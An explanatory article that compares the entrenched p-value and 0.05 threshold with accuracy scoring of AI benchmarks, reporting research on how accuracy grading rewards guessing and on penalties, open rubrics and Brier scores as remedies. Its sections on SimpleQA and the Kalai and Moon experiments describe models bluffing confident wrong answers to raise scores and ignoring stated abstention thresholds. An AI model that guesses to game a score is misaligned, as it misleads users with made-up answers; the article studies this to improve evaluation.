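# Replacing entrenched AI benchmark metrics: what the reform of statistics teaches

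## What are p-values and benchmark scores, and when is a measure entrenched?

Researchers in medicine, psychology and many other fields judge a study largely by its p-value, and above all by whether it is below 0.05. In artificial intelligence (AI), developers and customers compare language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, largely by the share of test questions each one answers correctly. Each of these figures is a headline metric, the one number people mainly use to judge and compare studies or models. Statisticians have objected to common uses of the p-value for decades, and journals, professional societies and funders have tried many ways to change them. Some AI researchers now want to change test scores too, because the usual scoring gives a model no more credit for an honest "I don't know" than for a wrong answer.

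### The p-value and the 0.05 line

A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis (the assumption being tested) and the statistical model's other assumptions were true. RealKM's *Statisticians respond to misuse and misinterpretation of “statistical significance” (p-values) in research* gives an example in which a new treatment does better than an old one in all five pairs of patients. The null hypothesis is that the two treatments are equally good, so the new one has a 1/2 chance of doing better in each pair. The p-value is the probability that it does better in all five, which is (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 0.03.

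The other assumptions here include that the pairs do not influence one another, and that nobody left a sixth pair out of the report because it went the wrong way. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a small p-value can result from the failure of any of the assumptions. Deciding what counts as "at least as extreme" also involves a choice. If five straight wins for the old treatment would have been just as surprising, both outcomes count, and the p-value doubles to 1/16, or about 0.06.

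The doubling would change the verdict under significance testing, which sorts results into "significant" and "not significant" by whether the p-value falls below a threshold, usually 0.05. The threshold began as a preference. *How to Use and Report on p-values* (Boscardin, Sewell and colleagues, 2024) quotes a 1926 passage in which the statistician Ronald Fisher favoured 5% but allowed that others might choose 2% or 1%. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson then used the threshold differently. Researchers who fix it in advance limit how often, over many repeated studies, they will reject a null hypothesis that is true. Present practice mixes the two ideas, and Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, blame this for the common mistake of reading a single study's p-value as the chance that its finding is wrong.

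A second example is a study imagined by Boscardin and colleagues. Trainees who practise placing a line into a vein on a simulator score 5 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than trainees with standard teaching, and p = 0.04. So if the simulator made no difference, and the other assumptions held, 4% of such studies would find a gap of 5 points or more in either direction. The calculation assumes that chance alone is at work, so it cannot give the probability that the simulator makes no difference. Boscardin and colleagues treat the p-value as that probability, in a tutorial meant to prevent misreadings, when they say there is a 4% chance that the gap is "just due to chance".

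Suppose researchers study 1,000 teaching methods, of which 100 help students, and their studies detect 80 of those 100. At a threshold of 0.05, about 45 of the 900 useless methods will also produce significant results. So about 45 of the 125 significant results, or 36%, are false alarms, even though all of them have p-values below 0.05.

A p-value also doesn't measure the size or importance of an effect. A large enough study can give a tiny p-value for a trivial effect. A small study can miss a large effect, so a p-value above 0.05 doesn't prove that there is no effect. Experts as well as beginners misinterpret p-values. Lytsy and colleagues reviewed 55 studies of how people with scientific or professional training read statistical results, with more than 15,000 participants. In one of those studies, participants answered whether a significant result proves a hypothesis and whether it gives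 the probability that a hypothesis is true. Only 10.7% of medical doctoral students and 12.5% of statisticians and epidemiologists got both questions right.

### The same result as an estimate

A researcher can report the simulator study differently, by leading with the effect size, meaning the estimated size of the difference: 5 points out of 100. Beside it goes a confidence interval, a range of values for the estimate, produced by a method that captures the true value at a stated rate, usually 95%. For a 5-point difference with p = 0.04 the interval runs from about 0.2 to 9.8 points. (With groups of reasonable size, that p-value puts the estimate about 2.05 standard errors from zero, so one standard error is about 2.4 points, and the interval extends 1.96 of them to each side. Boscardin and colleagues print 1 to 9, which would fit a p-value nearer 0.01.)

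Over many valid studies, the method for computing 95% confidence intervals produces intervals that contain the true value 95% of the time. This does not mean that a particular interval has a 95% chance of containing it.

Greenland and colleagues explain that the 95% interval consists of the effect sizes that a test would not reject at the 0.05 threshold. Zero lies just outside this one, so p is just under 0.05. The interval also shows that the data are compatible with both a benefit too small to matter and one of nearly ten points, a range that the word "significant" hides. But a reader can ignore that range and check only whether zero is inside the interval, which is significance testing again.

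### How an AI benchmark produces a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. The definition in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) also requires a community of researchers to adopt the tasks and the rule as its shared way of comparing methods, so a new test becomes a benchmark when other people report their results on it.

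Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, describe how they built SimpleQA, a benchmark from the AI company OpenAI. Human annotators wrote short factual questions with a single answer that would not change over time, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. For each question, the annotator looked at four answers from OpenAI's models and kept the question only if at least one was wrong. A second annotator then answered the question without seeing the first one's answer, and the researchers removed questions on which the two disagreed. This left 4,326 questions. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of them are still faulty.

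To test a model, an evaluator asks it every question and gives each response, with the reference answer, to another language model to grade. Such automated grading is now common enough to have official guidance. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, advises evaluators to check automated graders against human judgement on a sample. Wei and colleagues had already done so informally. They read 300 graded responses and disagreed with two of the grades.

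SimpleQA's grader sorts responses into correct, incorrect and not attempted. One question asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct. "I don't know" counts as not attempted. A response that names Weghorst but adds, with a hedge, that van Dijk may have scored too is incorrect, because it contradicts the reference answer. The results for four models of 2024, all long since superseded, show how differently models can behave:

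| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | 42.7% | 9.2% | 48.1% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 1.0% | 60.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 35.0% | 36.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 75.3% | 19.6% |

Accuracy (the "Correct" column) is the share of all questions answered correctly, with abstentions counted as failures. Abstention (the middle column) means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". GPT-4o's accuracy is more than nine points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but GPT-4o also gave a wrong answer to 61% of the questions, against 36% for Claude. Which model is preferable depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user. Accuracy ignores that harm, so guessing can't lower a model's score.

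Wei and colleagues did not want accuracy to stand alone. Their ideal model answers as many questions correctly as it can and leaves alone those on which it is not confident. But accuracy is often the headline metric for SimpleQA all the same, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out. ("Hallucinations" are confident, plausible falsehoods.)

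A benchmark score is also an estimate, like the 5 points in the simulator study. If we treat the 4,326 questions as a random sample of similar questions, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o's accuracy is about 36.8% to 39.6%. Under the international network's guide, evaluators should report such intervals or standard errors. Many benchmarks don't meet this standard. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, cites audits of widely used benchmarks that found no reporting of statistical significance.

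The public sees scores through leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on one or more benchmarks. Some leaderboards don't use an answer key. On Arena, people vote on which of two models did better, and the site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. The margins can be small. Stanford HAI reports that in March 2026 the best models from four companies were within 25 rating points of one another, at around 1,500.

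### The parallel

P-values and benchmark scores are both used to turn graded evidence into a yes or no. A p-value can fall anywhere from 0 to 1, but significance testing splits that range in two at 0.05. A model may be nearly sure of one answer and half-guessing at another, but the grader marks each only as right or wrong. Both measures also help to decide who gets rewarded. In *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), the American Statistical Association (ASA) warns that researchers use significance as a "license" to claim a finding, and lists funding, journal practices and careers among the things at stake. Kalai and colleagues argue that AI developers use accuracy and similar scores to choose which models to build on and release.

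### When a measure is entrenched

An entrenched metric is a measure that people keep using because others expect it, even though experts in the field widely criticise it. This happens when a researcher would rather report something else but reports the old number because they know an editor or a customer will look for it. Many other poor measures survive instead because nobody has noticed the flaw or nobody has anything better.

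The 0.05 threshold closely fits this description. In 2014 the statistician George Cobb wrote on an ASA forum that so many colleges teach it because scientists and journal editors still use it, and that they use it because their colleges taught it to them. Two years later, Wasserstein and Lazar conceded in their introduction to the ASA's statement on p-values that nothing in the statement was new and that statisticians had been warning about the same problems for decades "to little avail".

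An entrenched metric can still be useful. The ASA acknowledges in its statement that a p-value can be useful, and Wei and colleagues defend single-number scores as handy even when imperfect.

The case that accuracy is entrenched in AI is newer and has less evidence behind it. Kalai and colleagues examined popular benchmarks and found that the vast majority mark answers only right or wrong. They add that techniques for reducing false answers often lower accuracy too, which makes developers less likely to adopt them. This is consistent with entrenchment, but it is an argument from incentives. The researchers, most of whom worked at OpenAI, did not survey developers about whether they report accuracy against their own judgement.

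### What a reform can achieve

A campaign against an entrenched metric can succeed in three quite different senses.

Authors may add a new measure beside the old one. The sixth edition of the American Psychological Association's publication manual, as quoted in *High Impact = High Statistical Standards?*, sets complete reporting of tests, effect sizes and confidence intervals as the minimum for the association's journals. An author can report all of these and still base every conclusion on p < 0.05. In AI, the equivalent is to report a separate hallucination test beside the usual accuracy scores. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) considered this too weak because the older benchmarks would still dominate the leaderboards.

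The new measure can also replace the old one. The journal *Basic and Applied Social Psychology* did this in 2015, when its editors banned p-values. In AI, a benchmark's maintainers could keep the questions and change the scoring, so that a wrong answer loses points and an abstention does not. Replacement is the easiest result to verify, because anyone can check whether the old number is still reported.

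The remaining possibility is that people reason differently, which is what most reformers of statistics wanted. Establishing this requires examining the conclusions that authors and readers draw, because counting intervals in published papers can't show how people reason. Lytsy and colleagues summarise several experiments that examined those conclusions, and the results show that the format can help. Among Australian students, 39% took a non-significant result to mean "no effect" when they saw it as a significance test, but only 13% did when they saw a confidence interval.

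Replacing p-values with confidence intervals does not fully prevent misinterpretation. Another experiment showed published researchers the results of two studies that agreed with each other, though only one was statistically significant. Among researchers given confidence intervals, 94.7% of those who interpreted them without mentioning significance correctly judged the studies similar, compared with 40% of those who mentioned it. The researchers chose whether to mention significance, so part of the gap may reflect who already understood statistics better. A smaller experiment, with 66 doctoral students, looked for a "cliff effect", a sudden drop in confidence as a result crosses the 0.05 line. Students made fewer errors overall with intervals, but the cliff effect appeared more often with intervals than with p-values, the opposite of what the experimenters had expected.

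## Why does scoring by accuracy reward guessing, and which scores do not?

Reformers of accuracy scores have one advantage over reformers of the p-value, because they can prove in a few lines that accuracy rewards guessing. Kalai and colleagues set out the argument in a preprint in September 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026. A model that guesses when unsure tends to score higher on accuracy than an equally capable model that abstains, so developers who repeatedly choose models by accuracy end up with models that guess.

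The two papers also offer a theory that hallucinations first arise because a model trained to predict text will make mistakes about some facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, even if its training text contains no errors. The argument about scoring does not depend on this theory.

### Why an abstention is never the best response

Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". The model is given this rule but not the answer key.

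1. An abstention scores 0, whatever the key contains.
2. The expected score of any particular answer is simply the probability that it is right.
3. At least one possible answer is right, so these probabilities add up to at least 1.
4. The number of possible answers is finite, so the probabilities can't all be 0.
5. At least one answer therefore has an expected score above 0, and giving it beats abstaining.

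Kalai and colleagues call the proof trivial, but it matters because it assumes so little. Even a guess with a tiny chance of being right raises the expected score. In a post on OpenAI's website, they give the example of a model that doesn't know someone's birthday and says "September 10", which has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Ravikumar (2026) notes in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* that a blind guess on a multiple-choice test with four options is worth a quarter of a point on average. Web search doesn't change the result, because guessing still raises the expected score when the search finds no answer.

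The proof covers only how to earn the most points. Training experiments are needed to find out how much any actual model guesses because of the way developers score it.

### How much should a wrong answer cost?

The obvious repair is to deduct points for errors. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and let a wrong answer cost L points. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

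p − L(1 − p).

Answering pays when this is above 0. Multiplying out gives p + Lp > L, or p(1 + L) > L, and so

p > L/(1 + L).

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t. An examiner who has already chosen t can rearrange the formula and set L = t/(1 − t). The last two columns of the table give the expected score for a model that is 60% or 80% likely to be right.

| Error penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score at 60% | Expected score at 80% |
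|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The top row is ordinary accuracy, where every guess pays. In the bottom row even a model that is 80% sure should abstain. (The 2025 preprint prints a penalty of 2 beside the threshold of 0.75. That is a slip, since a penalty of 2 gives a threshold of two-thirds, and the *Nature* version has 3.)

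Giving credit for abstentions has the same effect as penalising errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0.75 and a wrong answer 0. Subtract 0.75 from each and divide by 0.25, and the scores become 1, 0 and −3, as in the third row of the table. Kalai and colleagues prefer to give credit for abstentions in their experiments because it is easier to explain. If abstaining earns 75% credit, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

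Neither the threshold rule nor the use of penalties is new. Ravikumar credits the threshold rule to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it. Kalai and colleagues list several big exams that have used penalties: India's JEE, NEET and GATE, the AMC mathematics contests in the United States, and earlier versions of the SAT and GRE.

The formula does not determine L, and wrong answers vary widely in how much harm they do. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of a lift.

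### Two models, rescored

The post on OpenAI's website compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on about half the questions, while the older o4-mini answered nearly all of them. The first three rows below are from Kalai and colleagues, and the scores are calculated from the formula.

| Per 100 questions | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
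|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Abstained | 52 | 1 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| Score with L = 0 (accuracy) | 22 | 24 |
| Score with L = 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Score with L = 3 | −56 | −201 |

By accuracy, o4-mini scores two points higher than the other model, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. With a penalty of one point per wrong answer (L = 1), it scores 47 points lower. The two models tie at a penalty of 2/49, or about 0.04 points per wrong answer, and any larger penalty reverses the order.

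Both scores are negative at L = 1, so a model that answered nothing would have scored higher, at 0. A model scores above 0 only if it answers more than a share t of its attempted questions correctly. At L = 1, t is one half, and the shares here were 46% (22 of 48) and 24% (24 of 99).

Kalai and colleagues ran the comparison again for the *Nature* version, where they call the newer model GPT-5-mini. Its accuracy was 16.0%, compared with 20.6% for o4-mini. They then told both models that abstaining would earn nothing and that they should make their best guess. GPT-5-mini's abstention rate fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. So o4-mini's initial lead in accuracy came from its readiness to guess.

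Ravikumar did the same arithmetic for the eight models in the original SimpleQA paper. GPT-4o, second by accuracy, drops to sixth with L = 1, below Claude 3 Haiku, which attempted only a quarter of the questions. OpenAI's o1-preview, first by accuracy, stays first with L = 1 but drops to fifth with L = 2. With either penalty, all eight models score lower than a model that always abstains.

That last result follows from the rule but is not much use to someone choosing a model. It also shows how much the choice of L matters. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) reports further rank reversals at penalties below 1, so fixing one penalty for a leaderboard in effect picks one of several rankings. Ravikumar proposes publishing scores for a range of thresholds so that each reader can use the one that matches how serious an error is for them.

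Some evaluators have fixed a penalty anyway. AA-Omniscience, a knowledge benchmark, uses L = 1. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses L = 4, and so a threshold of 80%, to test products that look up documents before answering. The products received only the questions, with no explanation of the scoring. This measures how often they abstain in the form customers get them, without instructions about risk, but a developer can reasonably complain about losing points under an unannounced rule.

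### What ten influential evaluations reward

To see how common it is for scoring to favour a guess, Kalai and colleagues examined four leaderboards as they stood in June 2025. Two were collections of existing tests: the Capabilities leaderboard of HELM, a long-running evaluation project, and the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked openly available models until updates stopped in 2025. The other two were for SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 software problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions from dozens of fields. After they removed overlaps, ten evaluations remained.

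Nine of them give no credit for "I don't know". On SWE-bench, for example, a model that admits it can't fix a bug scores the same as one that submits a broken fix. The exception is WildBench, which gives minimal credit. It uses another language model to grade responses to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way, and 5 or 6 to a fair one with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could score lower than a helpful-looking response with made-up facts.

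Kalai and colleagues reviewed only ten evaluations, chosen for their influence, so the review can't show what share of all benchmarks works this way. They point out that HELM's wider collection includes tests where "I don't know" is the right answer, such as a bias test that describes a Christian and a Muslim running from a bombing and asks who planted the bomb. But influential evaluations are the ones that matter for the argument, since developers have most reason to chase the scores that people look at. Ravikumar checked four older benchmarks, three of them not among the ten in any form, and found that none gave credit for abstaining.

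### Telling the model the rule

Besides a penalty, Kalai and colleagues propose that evaluators state the scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. With a threshold of 0.75, evaluators would tell the model to abstain if its chance of being right is below 75% and explain that an abstention counts as 75% correct. With a threshold of 0, they would tell it to make its best guess.

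Stating the scoring rule settles the complaint about fairness and removes a conflict between scores. If a model doesn't know the penalty for errors, it has to behave the same way whatever the penalty is, so a cautious model loses on accuracy and a bold one loses when errors are heavily penalised. A model that knows the penalty can adapt to it, so the same model can come first at every L. In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration, meaning that the model answers only when its chance of being right meets the stated threshold. An evaluator can check for it by comparing right and wrong answers across thresholds, without asking the model for a probability.

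Their experiment tested which kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple safeguard against hallucination. With the safeguard, the model answers a question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, the first answer stands; otherwise the response becomes "I don't know". The researchers tried this in February 2026 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four leading models of the time. Each cell gives the average score per question without the safeguard, then with it.

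| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | L = 1, no rule stated | Accuracy, told to guess | L = 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

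The safeguard lowered every model's score under ordinary grading. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 7 points, but its wrong answers also fell, from about 44% of questions to about 14% (the first column minus the second). A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard.

Every score rose when the researchers told the models the rule. Scores also rose in the second column, where the researchers deducted a point for each error without telling the models. So the penalty alone is enough for this safeguard to raise scores.

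In the third column, which the open rubric adds, the safeguard no longer lowers accuracy, but the safeguard there is a different one. Abstaining made no sense when the model was instructed to guess, so the researchers had it pick the better of its two answers instead. The small gains in that column come from having two tries. The figures without any safeguard are stronger evidence for stating the rule. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 just from an instruction to guess, and Grok 4 went from 0.02 to 0.22 at L = 1 when it was told about the penalty.

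At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, even though they had been given the rule. In all cases but one, they abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. Kalai and colleagues read this as strong overconfidence.

The experiment covers one benchmark, with default settings and a safeguard that needs three requests to the model instead of one. It shows what each score would reward, but not how developers would respond.

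Three of the four authors disclose that they work or used to work at OpenAI; the fourth, Santosh Vempala of the Georgia Institute of Technology, declares no competing interests. A company that sells models has a stake in how people score them, and the GPT-5-mini example makes a newer OpenAI product look better than an older one. The four-model experiment is less favorable to the company. GPT-5 ties for second place on accuracy but falls to third, behind Claude Opus 4.5, with an unannounced penalty of 1. The proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it, and the code for the experiment is public.

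Models may not follow the stated rule at all, which is a harder problem. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models. At a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", the rate jumped to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 made the rate fall by less than one percentage point, though it should have risen. The models were responding to the explicit option to abstain and ignoring the threshold.

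Moon also tested the models with a prompt that showed a model its own answer, gave the probability that it was right, stated the rule and asked whether to answer or abstain. The threshold still made almost no difference. This result may not carry over to leading models, since Moon's models are small and the four leading models in the *Nature* experiment did respond to the threshold, though too weakly. But it does mean that a high abstention rate under an open rubric doesn't prove that a model is taking the stakes into account. Moon recommends that evaluators also report whether decisions change with the threshold and which questions the model answered.

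### Asking for a probability instead

An evaluator can avoid thresholds by asking the model for the probability that its answer is right and scoring that probability. To reward honest reports, the evaluator needs a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they state the probability they believe.

The best-known example is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. An answer given with 90% confidence scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it is right and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it is wrong.

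Ravikumar describes two imaginary models that make a good test. One is right 70% of the time and always says it is 95% sure. The other is right 50% of the time and always says 50%. Their Brier scores are

0.7 × (0.95 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.95 − 0)² = 0.2725

0.5 × (0.5 − 1)² + 0.5 × (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25

The second model gets the better score, although it is right less often, because it is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the first model's stated confidence had been 70% instead of 95%, it would have scored 0.21 and won. In general, a model that is right with probability p and gives its confidence as q has an expected Brier score of (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on q, and it is smallest when q = p.

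Some scores that use confidence lack this property. In *VB* (2026), a benchmark on what is visible in images, a right answer earns more when the model is more confident, a wrong answer earns 0 at any confidence, and an abstention earns 0.25. The credit for abstaining discourages wild guesses, but once a model answers, reporting full confidence can raise its score and never lower it.

The Brier score can also be gamed, because a model that always gives a nonsense answer with 0% confidence gets a perfect score of 0. Kalai and colleagues make the same objection to the calibration error that Humanity's Last Exam reports alongside accuracy. They add that a model that is always right but attaches 0% confidence to its answers would get the worst possible calibration error. The Brier score would penalize this second model too, but not the first.

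So a Brier score needs accuracy beside it, and there is a natural way to combine them. Moon notes that proper scoring rules are mixtures of threshold scores. Take the version where a right answer earns 1, an abstention t and a wrong answer 0, and suppose the model answers whenever its stated confidence is above t. Averaging its score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

(1 + accuracy − Brier score) / 2.

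The model that is right 70% of the time now scores 0.71 and the one that is right half the time scores 0.63, so the score rewards knowledge again. The first model would score 0.745 if it reported its confidence honestly. The nonsense model scores 0.5, the same as if it always abstained. A single test that collects probabilities can therefore replace a whole series of penalties.

Scores that assess a model's confidence, such as the Brier score, require a meaningful probability for each answer. This is fairly easy to get for a multiple-choice question. For a computer program or a long solution, Ravikumar points out, evaluators have to construct the probability, for instance by sampling many responses and measuring how often they agree, and the method they choose affects the result. If a model may also abstain, its Brier score covers only the questions it answered, so a model that answers only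 easy ones will look better calibrated. Kalai and colleagues object that some users ignore warnings about low confidence, and that it may be better for those users if the model withholds a doubtful answer.

### What three grades leave out

Tests with open rubrics differ from ordinary use because people who ask a chatbot a question rarely say how sure it should be before answering. A model might follow confidence thresholds perfectly in a test and still bluff when nobody mentions one. Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated rule are more realistic. They also concede that a good test of this kind could check whether a model works out the stakes for itself, if evaluators could agree on how bad each error is.

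Sorting responses into right, wrong and abstained is also crude. The scheme has no category for a hedged answer such as "I would guess 1912", a sensible question back to the user, or the answer "autumn" from a model that isn't sure of the date. It counts all errors the same, whether they are off by a day or a century. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues call their own scheme a "false trichotomy" but defend it as better than a false dichotomy. For long responses such as biographies, they suggest counting any response that contains a falsehood as an error, but admit that counting the falsehoods would be more natural.

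Penalties also make mistakes in the answer key do more damage to a model's score. If a perfect model is marked wrong on the roughly 3% of SimpleQA questions that are faulty, its accuracy is 97%. With L = 9 it scores 0.97 − 9 × 0.03 = 0.70, the same as a model that gets 70% right and abstains on the rest. An audit found errors in about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. Ravikumar cites this audit in arguing that maintainers need to correct their answer keys before they change the scoring.

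## Why do researchers keep using a measure they know is flawed?

Researchers keep using an entrenched metric because they expect it of one another. Economists call this a coordination problem because each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. A field can therefore keep a measure that most of its members would gladly give up. Critics have also blamed career incentives, the way universities teach statistics, and misunderstanding. Defenders of the p-value reply that researchers keep it because it is useful. The right remedy depends on which of these causes matter most.

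### The cost of switching first

A small model with illustrative numbers shows how a field gets stuck. Each researcher reports either an old metric or a better new one. Either metric is worth more to a researcher when more peers report it, since those peers know how to read it and reward it. If a share s of the field has switched, the old metric is worth 3(1 − s) and the new one, being better, is worth 4s. A researcher gains by switching only when 4s > 3(1 − s), which means s must be above 3/7, or about 43%.

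| Share who have switched | Value of the old metric | Value of the new metric |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 | 0 |
| 20% | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 43% (3/7) | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 60% | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 100% | 0 | 4.0 |

If nobody else has switched, a researcher who switches drops from a value of 3 to almost nothing, even though everyone would get 4 if they all switched. The value also falls before it rises, with each researcher getting only 1.7 at the tipping point. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, similarly argue that changing real institutions requires large-scale coordination and that early adopters are often worse off for switching.

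Persuasion achieves little, because the researchers in the model already know that the new metric is better. Improving the new metric helps less than one might hope. If it were worth 8 times the share of researchers using it, instead of 4 times, the tipping point would still be 3/11, or 27%. It helps more if researchers believe that others are about to switch, for instance because all the leading journals have announced the same rule for the same date. A small specialty whose members mostly read one another could also switch by itself, because each researcher is affected only by which metric their own peers use.

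### Why the new metric usually joins the old one

In practice, authors don't have to choose, because a paper has room for both a p-value and a confidence interval. Suppose an author who reports both metrics gets the value of both, minus 0.4 for the extra work. Adding the new metric is then worthwhile once 10% of peers report it (4 × 0.1 = 0.4), instead of the 43% needed when authors must choose. But dropping the old metric saves only 0.4 and gives up 3 times the share of peers who still report it, so it is worthwhile only when that share is below about 13%. Once everyone reports both, each author gets 3 + 4 − 0.4 = 6.6, and an author who drops the old metric gets 4. So researchers add the new metric fairly easily and then keep reporting both.

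This outcome depends on researchers still getting separate credit for reporting the old metric. *Non-Exclusive Conventions and Social Coordination* (Goyal and Janssen, 1997) studies communities whose members can pay extra to remain able to use either of two conventions. When this flexibility costs little and people deal mainly with their neighbours, both communities adopt the convention that is better for everyone. At intermediate costs, the two conventions can coexist. In statistics, the equivalent would be every reviewer accepting a confidence interval in place of a p-value. An author who reports both would then gain nothing from the p-value and could drop it to save effort. But if even a few reviewers insist on p-values, and an author can't tell in advance who will review the paper, keeping them is the safe choice.

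Psychology seems to have added other statistics while largely keeping p-values. *Changes in methodological study characteristics in psychology between 2010-2021* (Böschen, 2023) covers 57,909 articles from 12 journals. It found that confidence intervals and effect sizes became more common after 2015, while the median number of p-values per article fell only from 14 to 12. Biomedicine has not fully made even these additions. *What Have We (Not) Learnt from Millions of Scientific Papers* (Ioannidis, 2019) reports that of 100 articles, 55 gave p-values and only 4 gave confidence intervals for every effect size.

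Reformers often propose adding new measures while keeping the old ones. *There is life beyond the statistical significance* (Ciapponi, Belizán and colleagues, 2021) recommends that researchers stop calling results significant or non-significant, but still report exact p-values alongside confidence intervals. In AI, *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes supervised exams with secret questions as a complement to open benchmarks, "not a replacement".

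### What a significant result buys

Some statisticians compare p-values to money. People accept a banknote because others will accept it from them, and researchers value a significant result because it gets them published, funded and promoted, whether or not it means what they think it means. This coordination problem also explains why a lecturer who doubts the p-value may still teach it first to medical researchers who have only a day for statistics. Those researchers have to be able to read existing papers.

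There is good evidence that publications matter for careers and that most published results are statistically significant. Smaldino and McElreath cite a study of junior evolutionary biologists hired by the CNRS, France's national research organisation, which found that new recruits averaged 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013. According to Ioannidis, 96% of the biomedical abstracts that use p-values have values of 0.05 or less. Neither finding shows that researchers would abandon p-values if they were no longer rewarded for publishing significant results.

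When Geoffrey Loftus took over the journal *Memory & Cognition* in the 1990s, he tried to remove the reward for routine p-values by asking authors for figures and confidence intervals instead. In *Statistical Rituals*, Gigerenzer (2018) recalls that Loftus complained bitterly about how many researchers refused the opportunity. Gigerenzer takes their refusal as a sign that they believed in the procedure and were not just following incentives. But a single journal can't remove the incentive, because researchers also send papers to other journals, apply for grants and look for jobs, where people still expected p-values. Under the coordination model, we would expect much the same resistance.

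### How poor methods can spread without cheating

Researchers might not need to respond to incentives at all. Smaldino and McElreath built a simulation in which 100 labs test hypotheses, 10% of which are true, and can publish a new finding only if the result is positive. Each lab has a level of power, meaning its chance of detecting a true effect, and a level of effort, meaning the care it takes to avoid false alarms. Effort lowers the false-positive rate but slows the lab down. For a lab with power W and effort e,

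false-positive rate = W / (1 + (1 − W)e).

All labs start with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75 on a scale from 1 to 100. This gives a false-positive rate of 0.8/16, the familiar 5%. The table compares such a lab with one whose effort is 15. The first two rows are from Smaldino and McElreath, and the rest follow from them.

| | Effort 75 | Effort 15 |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 5% | 20% |
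| Studies started per time step | 0.625 | 0.765 |
| Chance that a study is positive | 12.5% | 26% |
| New findings published per time step | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Share of those findings that are false | 36% | 69% |

The less careful lab publishes about two and a half times as much. At the end of each time step, an old lab closes and a successful lab founds a new one, which inherits its founder's methods with small random changes. Over many thousands of steps, careless methods take over, although no lab cheats or tries to game the system.

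Smaldino and McElreath then added replication to their model. A lab whose result failed to replicate lost 100 times the value of a paper, which should have favoured careful labs. Effort still fell to its minimum, even when half of all studies were replications. Careful labs could now do better on average than careless ones, but some careless labs escaped detection by luck. Those lucky labs had the best records of all, so they founded the new labs.

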